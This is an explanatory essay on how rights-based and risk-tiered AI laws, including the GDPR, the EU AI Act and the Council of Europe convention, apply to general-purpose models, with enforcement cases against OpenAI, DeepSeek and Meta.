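# Rights-based and risk-tiered AI laws and their reach over general-purpose models

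## Rights, risk tiers and general-purpose models: what is being compared

Most laws on artificial intelligence are rights-based, risk-tiered or a mixture of the two. A rights-based law gives people rights against those who build or use an AI system, including the rights to information, to an explanation, to contest a decision, to equal treatment and to redress. A risk-tiered law sorts AI systems by risk and imposes heavier duties, or a ban, on the higher tiers. Legislators in the European Union, Brazil, Canada, South Korea and several US states have worked with one or both designs, usually with particular uses in mind, such as hiring or credit scoring. A general-purpose model (also called a foundation model) can do many different tasks, and companies can build it into many products, so it has no one particular use. The large language models behind today's chatbots are familiar examples.

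### One model, three uses

Suppose an employer's software uses a general-purpose model to rank job applications and places one applicant near the bottom. A patient types symptoms into a chatbot built on the same model and gets an answer. Someone else uses the model to plan a cyberattack on a company's network.

Under a rights law, a lawyer starts from the person affected and what that person may claim. The applicant fits this approach easily because they are an identifiable person facing a decision with consequences, and they have plausible claims to an explanation and to freedom from discrimination. The patient had a conversation but was not the subject of a decision. Data protection law may cover the symptoms the patient typed in, but a bad answer is hard to turn into a claim until it injures someone. The attacked company has a grievance against the attacker, but nobody used an AI system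 to decide anything about the company, and it may never learn that a model was involved.

Under a tiered law, the lawyer starts from the class of use. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, includes employment in its list of high-risk uses. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are meant to help companies apply that list. In *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), the law firm DLA Piper reads them to mean that tools which filter, score or rank candidates will typically count as high-risk. The patient's chatbot may be high-risk if its developer offers it as a medical device, but the answer is less clear for an all-purpose assistant. The cyberattack is not on the list. A system's class depends on its intended purpose, and the European Commission treats misuse as, by definition, a use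 outside that purpose. Developers must consider reasonably foreseeable misuse only if their system is already in the high-risk class.

### Where the two designs come from

*Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (Orwat, Bareis and colleagues, 2022) contrasts rights-based rules, which apply whatever the level of risk, with a risk-based approach, in which regulators adjust their efforts to the risk. They do this partly to save resources and partly to avoid stifling innovation.

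The claims in a rights law are older than AI. Anti-discrimination statutes, such as Germany's General Equal Treatment Act of 2006, and to a large extent the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016, rely heavily on the affected person to notice the harm and seek redress. The GDPR also contains a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, which presupposes a decision and a person it concerns. Park (2023), in *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation*, describes how legislators elsewhere, including in US states, transplanted that right into their own laws on automated decisions.

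Risk tiers have more varied origins. One is product safety regulation, under which a maker has to show that a product is safe before selling it. In *Regulating the Risks of AI*, Kaminski (2023) cites the Delaney Clause of 1958 as an early American example. The clause was a zero-tolerance rule for food additives that research had shown might cause cancer. Kaminski also notes that the Commission's draft AI Act used the existing framework of EU product safety law.

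The other line concerns how regulators spend their time. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, traces it to Britain in the 1990s, where policymakers worried about over-regulation wanted to concentrate effort on the riskiest firms and let the others get on with business. Australia's financial supervisor has worked this way since 1999. European meat inspection is similar. Farmers and abattoirs exchange information about food risks, and animals that show signs of a risk are examined further. A tiered AI law takes its checks before sale from product safety, and its light treatment of the lower tiers from the wish to ration regulatory effort.

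This history helps explain why "risk-based" has no agreed meaning. Fry points out that even under the same EU food rules, national authorities measure and evaluate risk quite differently. But risk-based regimes all require somebody to decide who or what is at risk, how much risk is tolerable, how to assess it, how to sort it into categories, and what resources or institutions to attach to each category. Fry takes this list from the regulation scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin.

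Kaminski finds at least four models behind the one label:

- numerical risk assessment of the kind that US agencies developed between the 1960s and the 1980s;
- democratic oversight, as in the US statute on environmental impact statements;
- a British version that allocates enforcement capacity according to risk;
- enterprise risk management, in which a company manages its own risks with the help of published standards.

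These models differ in how binding the rules are and in who answers to whom, so the label alone tells a reader little about what a company must do. (The rights label is contested too: *The Illusory Normativity of Rights-Based AI Regulation* (2025) treats the EU's rights language as risk management in practice, while *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) finds the two compatible.)

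### Models, systems and the chain between them

Recital 97 of the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) describes models as essential components of AI systems that become systems only when further parts, such as a user interface, are added. Under Recital 100, the resulting system is general-purpose if it can serve a variety of purposes. A chatbot that takes any question therefore qualifies, while a recruitment tool built on the same model that can only rank applications does not. The Act has no separate category for AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. The European Commission expects an agent typically to contain a general-purpose model and, because it usually has some interface, to be a system as well.

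The distinction matters in practice because a duty written for systems may fit models badly. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* gives an example. The Act's drafters defined "serious incident" with only AI systems in mind, and did not change the definition when they added model rules that rely on it.

A chain of companies stands between the model and the person it affects. The developer (the "provider" in EU terms) builds a model or system and puts it on the market. The deployer uses a system in its own activity, as the employer does in the hiring case. Other companies may come between them, such as one that adapts the model to a field and another that integrates it into an application. Wang and Barocas (2025), in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, contrast this with older predictive systems, which do one task, such as estimating whether a borrower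 will repay. The developer and deployer often built those systems together and both knew what they were for, whereas the developer of a general-purpose model may not know that a given employer exists.

That distance matters legally because liability usually depends on whether a company could foresee the harm. Courts do not hold telephone makers liable for crimes that people plan by telephone. Wang and Barocas worry that adaptation changes the product itself, so a court may be unable to separate one company's contribution from another's. They don't conclude that model developers should escape responsibility, because developers are few, powerful, and in control of what they release. The AI Act deals with part of the problem of dividing responsibility by letting a deployer take on the developer's obligations if it repurposes a general-purpose system in a way that makes it high-risk. This could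 happen to an employer that uses an ordinary chatbot to rank job applicants.

### Why neither design fits the model itself

A list of uses works well for classifying products that have a specific use. For a general-purpose system, the European Commission looks for the intended use in the developer's instructions, terms of service, sales materials and technical documentation. If these present the system as broadly applicable and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the draft guidelines treat those uses as part of its purpose, and the system is high-risk. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing contradicts it. DLA Piper says this is in effect a presumption against broadly marketed systems and may be hard to rebut.

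The guidelines are a non-binding draft, and under a 2026 amendment the rules for listed high-risk uses apply only from December 2027. But even under final guidelines, two developers could sell systems built on the same model, describe them differently, and end up in different tiers. The presumption also applies only to listed uses, which do not include help with a cyberattack, however broadly a developer advertises a chatbot.

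Predictive systems used in hiring, credit and tenant screening all help make decisions about people, so they raise much the same concerns about fairness, transparency and accountability. These shared concerns let legislators write general rights to notice, explanation and protection from bias. Wang and Barocas argue that general-purpose models lack this common ground. The same model can write a children's story, draft a contract or produce computer code, and the corresponding concerns (unsuitable content, invented legal citations and security holes) have no shared regulatory aim. Rights over decisions still protect a rejected applicant, but they cover little of what these models do beyond such decisions.

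General-purpose models are also harder to test. This complicates both kinds of law, since both use impact assessments, which are documented studies of how a system may affect people's rights or safety. Evaluators can check a predictive system against held-back data with known outcomes, but a general-purpose model has no single task and so no single set of correct answers. They test its broad capabilities instead, and Wang and Barocas report that the link between those results and performance in a real job is often tenuous, especially once a deployer has adapted the model.

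Park would avoid the problem by not defining general-purpose models. His proposal separates training a model from deploying it for a specific task, and sets objectives by type of task. For example, the objectives are fairness and explainability where AI allocates opportunities, and preventing infringement and misuse where it generates content. This suits the hiring case well but is less helpful where the danger comes from what a model would enable anyone who obtained it to do.

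### A trigger at the level of the model

Legislators have a third device for that situation, the model-level trigger. A trigger is the fact that brings a system, model or company under a duty. In the designs described so far, it is a listed use or a decision about a person. A model-level trigger is a fact about the model: the amount of computation used to train it, a capability it has shown, or its designation by an authority.

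Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Because it is a total and not a speed, a company that trains on many chips for a month can reach the same figure as one that trains on a few chips for a year. Training compute is only a rough first indication of what a model can do, and it does not indicate how people will use it.

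Regulators can check a compute threshold and apply it before anyone has deployed the model. But Wang and Barocas note that it may leave out a misinformation bot trained with little compute and include a harmless climate model. Developers have also achieved leading results with much less compute, and large gains by adapting models after training. Wang and Barocas also object to measuring capability, which seems more direct, because testing the model alone ignores the users and organisations through which harm comes about. This objection is stronger for hiring than for hacking, because whether a recruitment tool discriminates depends heavily on how the employer sets it up, whereas testers can examine a model's skill at breaking into networks before it has any deployer.

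Wang and Barocas would use technical triggers only as a last resort, for severe and plausible risks that rules about uses cannot practically address, and where the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024), in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, are more willing to regulate AI as a technology, not only its applications.

A model-level trigger determines who has a duty but not what the duty is, so it can be used in either kind of law. A rights-based law could use it to give people a right to information about the largest models. A tiered law can add a separate set of duties alongside its tiers, as the EU's did. The Commission's 2021 proposal graded AI systems by risk. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* briefing, the Parliament and the Council of member-state governments then added a chapter on general-purpose models. The final Act still regulates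 systems according to their risks, but it regulates these models according to their capabilities.

### Two scales of harm, and the moment of intervention

Individual harm, such as a wrongful refusal of credit or a biased ranking, affects an identifiable person. Catastrophic harm has a single cause but affects very many people or society, as in an AI-assisted biological attack or the loss of human control over an AI system. The same kind of use can lead to either. For example, an intruder who steals one customer's records and an intruder who shuts down a region's electricity may have asked a model similar questions.

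Catastrophic harm is hard to fit into risk tiers because tiers depend on judgments about how likely and how serious a harm is, and regulators have almost no basis for estimating the probability of events with little or no historical record. Fry goes further and argues that some AI technologies present deep uncertainty, which is not risk in the proper sense. Catastrophic harm is also a problem for rights-based laws, because the people it would affect have no claim to bring until it happens.

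A law can impose duties before harm occurs, such as testing, documentation or a licence, or provide remedies afterwards, such as compensation. Kaminski sets out the usual case for acting beforehand: causes are hard to prove inside an opaque system, programmers may not foresee what it will do, lawsuits need expensive expertise, and some harms stay latent for years. Kolt (2024) adds that AI developers are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harms they cause. Liability also loses its deterrent effect when harms are very large, because a company with a billion dollars to lose can lose no more than that, whether it does a billion dollars of damage or a hundred billion. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* proposes addressing this with punitive damages. When an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have become a catastrophe, the company would also pay for the larger risk it ran.

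Prevention also has drawbacks. Kaminski warns that risk regulation usually assumes people will keep using the technology, deals poorly with harms that are hard to quantify, and does not typically compensate the injured. A developer could complete every required assessment, and the rejected applicant would still receive nothing. Risk-tiered laws tend to focus on prevention and rights-based laws on redress, but the division is not strict. The GDPR already combines individual rights with impact assessments that companies must carry out in advance.

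*Mapping AI Policy* (2026) sorts AI legislation by the harm it addresses, the design of the intervention and the actor it targets. For general-purpose models, laws can be sorted in much the same way by three features. The first is which models a law covers and what triggers that coverage. The second is who can enforce it: the person harmed, a regulator or a public prosecutor. The third is whether it covers harms to individuals, such as an applicant losing out on a job, harms to whole regions, such as a power outage, or both.

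## Rights law without tiers: data protection and the Council of Europe convention

In March 2023, more than a year before the EU adopted the AI Act, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and ChatGPT went offline there. The authority relied on the GDPR, which applies to the processing of personal data and does not sort AI systems into tiers. Personal data is any information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. The organisation that decides why and how to process the data, called the controller, needs a legal basis and has duties to the people the data is about. A developer that copies a discussion forum into its training data is a controller, whatever purpose it later sells the model for.

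Five of the rights in the GDPR matter most for general-purpose models:

- **Access (Article 15).** A person can ask whether a controller processes their data, and can obtain a copy.
- **Correction (Article 16).** The controller must correct inaccurate data without undue delay.
- **Erasure (Article 17).** The controller must delete data on certain grounds, one of which is that it processed them unlawfully.
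- **Objection (Article 21).** A person can object to processing that rests on the controller's "legitimate interest", and the controller must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue.
- **Automated decisions (Article 22).** The right not to be subject to a solely automated decision applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and specific legislation.

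Most of these rights assume that the controller can find the data about a particular person, and Article 22 applies only to decisions. Both conditions are difficult to apply to trained models.

### A false sentence about a named person

Suppose a chatbot tells a user that Anna Keller, a dentist, lost her licence for fraud. The statement is false, and she asks the company to correct it. The right to correction covers her case, because a false statement about an identifiable person is still personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, accepts in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that people may obtain inaccurate as well as accurate personal data from a model.

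If the company kept a register of dentists, it could correct Keller's entry, but a language model has no such entry. During training, the developer repeatedly adjusts billions of numerical weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next word or part of a word. The sentence about fraud may appear nowhere in the training data, and the model may have produced it because it was a plausible continuation of the question.

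Four Canadian privacy regulators investigated how OpenAI handles requests like Keller's. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), the company first checks that the information relates to the person asking and that the model produced the error. It then considers the case individually. If technical limits prevent a correction, it puts the person's verified details on a blocklist, which keeps them out of ChatGPT's answers.

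The blocklist filters the chatbot's output without changing the model. The chatbot stops calling Keller a fraud, but it may also stop telling people that she is a dentist. If several dentists share her name, OpenAI may be unable to verify that the statement is about her, and the regulators found that people in this position had no adequate remedy. The investigation did not cover products that other companies build on OpenAI's models, and Keller might have to find each company and ask again.

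OpenAI has since added a method that is closer to real correction. When someone asks about a person who has requested a correction, the company can make the model more likely to search the web and use what it finds. This should work well for a politician with an up-to-date official biography, but it is less useful for a dentist whose name hardly appears online or appears mainly on a page repeating the error.

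Keller would have similar difficulties with access. OpenAI told the regulators that it gives people information from its training data only where it can verify that the information relates directly and uniquely to them. Otherwise it tells them only whether their name appears. The company said this was because the data is unstructured. The regulators accepted that this was a real technical problem but still found a breach, because OpenAI had chosen to collect so much personal information with so few limits.

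OpenAI said that "untraining" a model to erase particular information is not currently feasible. It responds to erasure requests by using the blocklist again and filtering the information out of future training runs. The old model keeps what it learned, so Keller has to wait for a new one before anything changes inside the product.

An objection is most useful before training. The EDPB suggests that developers leave a reasonable time between collecting data and using it, and offer an unconditional opt-out from the start. It also suggests a list on which people can identify themselves and the websites where their data appears. These measures help people who know that a developer is about to use their data. Facebook can notify its own users, but a company that scrapes the web usually has no contact with the people whose posts it collects.

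Article 22 does not help Keller, because the chatbot answered a question and made no decision. That would change if a clinic used the chatbot to screen job applicants. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that an automated credit score can itself be a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. On that reasoning, a company that sells a ranking tool could be responsible along with the employer that relies on it. The argument is much harder to extend to the developer of the underlying model, which is further removed from the decision.

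The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) mentions complaints much like Keller's. The security researcher Lukasz Olejnik filed one in Poland about invented biographical details, and the privacy group noyb filed one in Austria in April 2024 about accuracy. By March 2026, only the Italian authority had published a final decision about the period when OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

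### When the model itself contains personal data

Keller's dispute is about what the chatbot says. A larger question is whether the model's weights are personal data even when nobody is using the model. If they are, storing, selling and running the model all count as processing, and a data protection authority can act against the model as well as its answers. National authorities had no common position, so in September 2024 the Irish authority asked the EDPB for an opinion, which the board adopted on 17 December 2024.

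According to the EDPB, a model may not be anonymous even though it consists of numbers, because information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in the weights and someone may be able to extract it. A model counts as anonymous only if two probabilities are insignificant: that someone could directly extract personal data about people in the training set, and that queries would produce such data, whether or not the user intended it. Both assessments must consider all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

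A developer cannot avoid the GDPR just by asserting that its model is anonymous. According to the EDPB, some models cannot count as anonymous, such as one adapted to imitate a particular person's voice or one designed to answer questions with personal data from its training set. For other models, the data protection authority has to assess the individual case, starting with the developer's documentation. Relevant evidence includes steps to limit the personal data collected and tests of resistance to extraction attacks.

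The opinion also covers the legal basis for training, which is usually legitimate interest because developers can rarely get consent from everyone who appears on the web. The EDPB allows this if the interest is lawful, clearly stated and real, if the developer needs the data and has no less intrusive way to pursue that interest, and if the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it. Weighing those rights includes considering what people could reasonably expect. Someone who posted on a forum in 2012, for example, may not have known that the post was still public or that a company might train a chatbot on it.

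If the developer had no valid basis, what happens to the model depends on whether it still contains personal data and on who uses it:

| Situation | Consequence, according to the EDPB |
|---|---|
| The model retains personal data and its developer runs it | The authority decides case by case whether the unlawful training also makes the later use unlawful |
| The model retains personal data and another company runs it | The authority also considers whether that company properly checked how the developer had trained the model |
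| The developer trained the model unlawfully but then made it truly anonymous | The GDPR does not apply to running the model, so the earlier breach does not affect its operation |

An authority that finds a breach can impose a fine or a temporary limit on processing, or order the developer to erase the data it used unlawfully. If those data cannot be separated from the rest, the authority can order the developer to erase the whole dataset or the model itself, provided this is proportionate. Retraining the model may be a less drastic solution.

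Deleting a model would be a very severe remedy, and the EDPB attaches conditions to it. Authorities may weigh the seriousness of the breach, the risk to the people concerned, the amount of data, and whether the measure is technically and financially feasible. The rule on anonymised models also gives developers an incentive to anonymise a model after training it unlawfully. An authority can still punish the original training, but the developer can lawfully keep running the model. This outcome makes sense if the aim is to protect the people in the data, who face no further intrusion, but less so if the aim is to stop companies from profiting from unlawful training.

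### Italy's case against OpenAI

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, it had no office in the EU, so any national data protection authority could act for people in its own country. On 20 March 2023 a fault let some users see the titles of other users' conversations, and ten days later the Italian authority, the Garante, imposed an emergency ban. It cited the breach, doubts about OpenAI's legal basis and transparency, and the lack of age checks.

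OpenAI suspended access from Italy and negotiated. On 11 April the Garante suspended the ban and ordered changes. The Cross-Border Data Forum reports that within weeks OpenAI had published a privacy notice, introduced an opt-out from training and set up age verification.

The Garante did not penalise OpenAI until 2 November 2024, when it fined the company €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. It found that OpenAI had not identified a legal basis before it began training on personal data, had told people too little, had no system for checking users' ages and had not reported the March 2023 breach to the Garante. OpenAI had also not run an information campaign the Garante ordered in April 2023.

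On 18 March 2026 the Court of Rome (2026) annulled the decision on grounds of competence, without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with its main or only EU establishment in one country deals with that country's authority as lead regulator for cross-border processing. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary in March 2023, and the Irish authority recognised it as the company's establishment on 15 February 2024, less than three weeks after the Garante opened formal proceedings. The court held that the Garante should have transferred the case to Ireland at that point.

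The Garante had argued that it was still competent over violations that had ended by February 2024, and it had sent Ireland only the material on continuing ones. The dispute was partly about a 2019 EDPB opinion, under which such changes of establishment "mainly" concern continuing violations. The court took "mainly" to mean that finished violations could also be affected. Competence depended on whether an authority had reached a final decision before the change, and the Garante had not. PPC Land (2026) reports two further reasons the court gave: a test based on the type of violation would force courts to examine the merits just to determine competence, and other European authorities had passed their OpenAI files to Ireland.

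Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape?*, argue that this leaves a gap. The Irish authority's competence comes from OpenAI's Irish establishment, which did not exist when the company launched ChatGPT. They doubt that Ireland can punish conduct that ended before the establishment existed, and if it can't, nobody can. PPC Land takes the less pessimistic view that the questions now fall to Ireland, at least in principle. The court's rule is simple, but it lets a company change its regulator in the middle of a case. Christakis and Monga suggest that the EU's Court of Justice may have to settle the point.

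The Garante has temporarily removed its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) because of the judgment, according to a notice on the decision's page. No appeal seems to have been reported. The emergency order of 2023 led to changes in the product within weeks, but the fine imposed nineteen months later has so far had no effect.

### Orders against DeepSeek, X and Meta

The Garante acted even faster against DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose chatbot millions of people downloaded in January 2025. When it asked the companies behind the service for information, they replied, according to the Garante's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante called the reply wholly insufficient and issued an order the same day, 30 January.

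The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) immediately barred the companies behind DeepSeek from processing the data of people in Italy while the Garante continued to investigate. Disobeying the order can lead to criminal penalties as well as fines. The companies' claim that they do not operate in Italy looks weak, because Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, recorded in a separate consumer protection case that DeepSeek's web chat had been accessible from Italy since November 2023. The ban was still in place in March 2026, when the Cross-Border Data Forum described the service as effectively excluded from the Italian market.

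DeepSeek has no establishment in the EU, so about a dozen European authorities are investigating it in parallel. Christakis and Monga point out that, under the Court of Rome's reasoning, DeepSeek could defeat every pending fine by opening a European office and having it recognised in time. DeepSeek also publishes the weights of its main models, so an Italian company can run a copy on its own servers without sending DeepSeek any data. The ban on DeepSeek does not stop this, though the company has its own duties under the GDPR.

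Ireland's data protection authority has intervened at the training stage, when an objection is most useful. In June 2024 it persuaded Meta to pause plans to train models on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram in Europe. Meta resumed in May 2025 with clearer notices, a better objection process and output filters. In August 2024 the authority applied urgently to the Irish High Court to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train the chatbot Grok. X agreed to stop permanently, and the case ended that September.

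On 2 July 2024, Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, ordered Meta to suspend its use of Brazilians' personal data to train generative AI, with a fine of 50,000 reais for each day of noncompliance. Congress was still considering an AI bill, so the ANPD relied on the general data protection law, which resembles the GDPR. It faulted Meta for relying on legitimate interest as its legal basis, giving users unclear information, making it hard for them to object, and using children's data without proper safeguards. Meta responded by withdrawing some generative AI features in Brazil.

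The suspension lasted about two months. The ANPD lifted it on 30 August after Meta agreed to notify users, simplify the objection form and leave out data from the accounts of under-18s. Meta was then able to train its models. The Irish negotiation with Meta ended in much the same way. Both authorities won changes to how Meta collected data, but neither sought to limit what the resulting models could do.

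### Canada's four regulators and one company

The Canadian investigation shows how much depends on the wording of a privacy law. The federal commissioner opened a case in April 2023 after a complaint that OpenAI had used someone's personal information without consent. The regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta joined in May. They examined GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time, and published their findings on 6 May 2026, after OpenAI had retired both models.

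All four regulators accepted that developing ChatGPT was a legitimate purpose, but found that OpenAI had collected too much from the public web, including sensitive details and information about children, and had not obtained valid consent. More than 99% of the data for the main training stage came from publicly accessible sources. The federal, Alberta and British Columbia regulators also found a breach of the duty of accuracy. OpenAI had tested its models on subjects such as history and mathematics but had never assessed the general accuracy of their output about people.

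The regulators reached different outcomes under their four laws, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder*. The federal commissioner considered the complaint well founded but conditionally resolved, because OpenAI now filters personal details out of its training data and has promised further changes. Alberta and British Columbia, whose statutes have stricter consent rules, considered it unresolved because they concluded that OpenAI had not obtained consent for scraped data and could not obtain it. Quebec considered the consent issue unresolved and most other issues conditionally resolved.

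Read literally, the finding in Alberta and British Columbia means that a company cannot lawfully build a model like ChatGPT from the open web under those two laws. Yet ChatGPT remained available. The Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) notes that the federal commissioner can only make non-binding recommendations, while the provincial regulators can issue orders. The Alberta and British Columbia regulators nevertheless joined in the recommendations and agreed to monitor whether OpenAI keeps its promises. Regulators may hesitate to shut down a service with millions of users over a defect that every competitor shares.

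OpenAI's commitments had deadlines of three and six months, so the last were due in early November 2026. It must send the regulators quarterly reports until it has met them all. The commitments include warning signed-out users before their first prompt, making exports of personal data more readable, and testing a safeguard against revealing the names and birth dates of public figures' children. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada argued in its news release on the case that the investigation showed the need for more modern privacy law, the subject of Bill C-36.

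### Where personal data runs out

Data protection authorities acted early against the developers of general-purpose models, and they did not have to decide what the models were for. They could target a whole service or a training run, but only because personal data were involved. The Canadian regulators wrote that OpenAI's failures had exposed people to foreseeable "individual and social harms beyond privacy", and that these harms lay outside their mandate.

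When someone plans a cyberattack with a chatbot, the GDPR requires the developer to handle any personal data in the prompts lawfully, but it does not require the developer to find out whether the model is good at breaking into networks. If the attacker steals customer records, the clearest duties fall on the company that was attacked, which was required to have adequate security and must normally report the breach within 72 hours.

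Data protection law may not apply to other dangerous models at all. A model trained only on viral genomes contains no information about identifiable people, even if it could help someone design a pathogen. Even for a chatbot trained on personal data, the factors the EDPB lists for deciding whether to erase a model concern the breach and the people in the data. An authority that wanted to withdraw a model because it could help with a biological attack would first have to find a privacy violation, and the developer could fix that violation without making the model any safer.

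### The Council of Europe convention

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (Council of Europe, 2024) is a human rights treaty whose scope does not depend on personal data in this way. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU and with more members, opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The convention covers activities throughout the life of an AI system that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It has no list of high-risk uses and no compute threshold, and it covers general-purpose systems on the same terms as any others.

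The Council of Europe convention binds states, which then have to act through their own law. Article 14 requires them to provide accessible and effective remedies where AI activities violate human rights, to the extent that their international obligations already require remedies. States must ensure that authorised bodies and, where appropriate, the people affected receive information about systems that could significantly affect human rights. The information must be sufficient for those people to contest decisions that a system made or substantially influenced and, where relevant, the use of the system. They must also be able to complain to an authority.

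Article 15 adds procedural safeguards where a system significantly affects someone's human rights. States must also seek to ensure, as appropriate for the context, that people know when they are dealing with an AI system and not a human. A patient using a medical chatbot would benefit from that rule even without being the subject of a decision. A rejected job applicant's right to contest extends to decisions that AI "substantially informed", so it is wider than Article 22 of the GDPR.

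The convention also regulates risk. Article 16 requires states to have measures for identifying, assessing, preventing and mitigating risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures should reflect the severity and probability of the harm, and should include monitoring, documentation and, where appropriate, testing before first use. States must also consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. The convention leaves states to decide whether and how to divide risks into levels.

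The most important compromise for general-purpose models concerns private companies, which build nearly all of them. States must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, states must declare whether they will apply the convention's principles and obligations directly or take "other appropriate measures" to address the risks.

The declarations listed in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* differ on how to treat private companies. Norway will apply the convention's obligations to them, while Ukraine has chosen other measures. The EU will apply the obligations through the AI Act, possibly supplemented by other EU law, so the convention may add little to the duties that a developer selling in Europe already has.

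The convention is not yet in force. By late October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. Entry into force requires five ratifications, at least three from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, so four more are needed. Even then, the convention will have no court or complaints body of its own. States will report to a conference of the parties, and individuals will depend on national law.

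In principle, the convention can reach large-scale harm that data protection law misses. An AI-assisted attack that cut off a region's electricity would threaten the right to life whether or not anyone's data leaked, and a state could require developers to assess that risk under Article 16. But the text does not explicitly require the state to test models for such capabilities, and several exclusions concern areas close to the most dangerous uses. The convention does not cover national defence. States also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still comply with international law.

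The convention also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could itself interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It would probably not cover a developer's test of a new model's hacking skills on an isolated network, but it would cover the same test on a working hospital's computers.

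## The EU AI Act: tiers for uses, a separate layer for models

Data protection authorities could act against ChatGPT regardless of its purpose, but under the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act, a system's purpose determined nearly all of its developer's duties. The proposal contained no separate rules for models. The European Parliament and the Council of member-state governments worked those out in 2022 and 2023, when much of the Act was already drafted. The rules for uses and the rules for models now work differently and apply from different dates.

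### Four tiers, sorted by purpose

The European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act* briefing describes the 2021 proposal as focused on specific uses of AI systems and the risks of those uses. It had four tiers, which the final Act kept:

- banned practices, such as social scoring;
- high-risk systems, which companies may sell if they meet detailed requirements;
- systems with transparency duties only, for which eucrim's *Commission Proposes Artificial Intelligence Act* gives the example of chatbots;
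- everything else, such as spam filters, with no duties under the proposal.

Most of the Act's rules concern the high-risk tier, which a system can enter in two ways. The first covers AI that is a product such as a medical device or a toy, or a safety component of one, if product safety law requires an outside check before the product is sold. The second covers uses listed in Annex III, which include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks, control the quality of its training data, keep technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and make the system accurate, robust and secure. The developer must demonstrate all this in a conformity assessment before selling the system.

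A system's tier depends on its "intended purpose", which the European Commission's *Article 3* page defines as the use that the developer intends and describes in its documents, including the context and conditions of use. A company that sells software for sorting customers' emails by topic has no high-risk duties, but if it sells the same software unchanged for sorting job applications, it probably has all of them.

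The final Act also lets developers exempt a system on the list from the tier if, under conditions set out in Article 6, it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. To do so, the developer documents that assessment and registers the system in an EU database.

This relies heavily on the developer's own description, but it makes sense for ordinary products. The maker of sorting software usually knows what customers will sort with it, and the risk depends on what they sort.

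### Why general-purpose models fell outside

OpenAI had released GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, in 2020, so general-purpose models already existed when the Commission wrote its proposal. Applying the 2021 draft to such a model shows where the tiers stopped working:

1. The duties attached to AI systems, and a model that other companies use through a programming interface is only a component of their systems.
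2. Even if a lawyer treated the model as a system, its tier depended on an intended purpose. A developer offering a model that writes any kind of text has not named a use on the list.
3. Without a listed use, the developer had at most the transparency duty for chatbots.
4. The high-risk duties began when another company gave the model a purpose, for example by building it into recruitment software. That company then had to answer for training data it had never seen and a model it could not inspect.
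5. Help with a cyberattack never counted, because nobody sells a chatbot for that purpose.

Industry groups did not necessarily see this as a gap. The employers' federation BusinessEurope objected that broad regulation of general-purpose AI "defies the logic of the risk-based approach". This is a fair description of the logic, since if risk comes from use, the company that chooses the use should have the duties. But the recruitment software company would then be responsible for a bias that the model acquired in training and that the company cannot easily remove, and no one but the attacker would be responsible for the cyberattack.

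### The Council's answer and the Parliament's

The governments acted first on general-purpose systems. On 17 May 2022, they discussed a French draft that defined these systems by tasks such as image and speech recognition, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*. The Council agreed its position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

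The Council's text stayed close to the tiers. It covered general-purpose systems that companies might use in high-risk systems, but did not apply the high-risk rules to them directly. According to *A new approach to regulating AI* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2022), the Commission would later specify how those rules should apply, after an impact assessment that considered the systems' characteristics and technical feasibility. Bitkom (2022), the German digital industry association, objected that a question with such consequences for companies should be settled in the legislation itself, not by the EU's administration.

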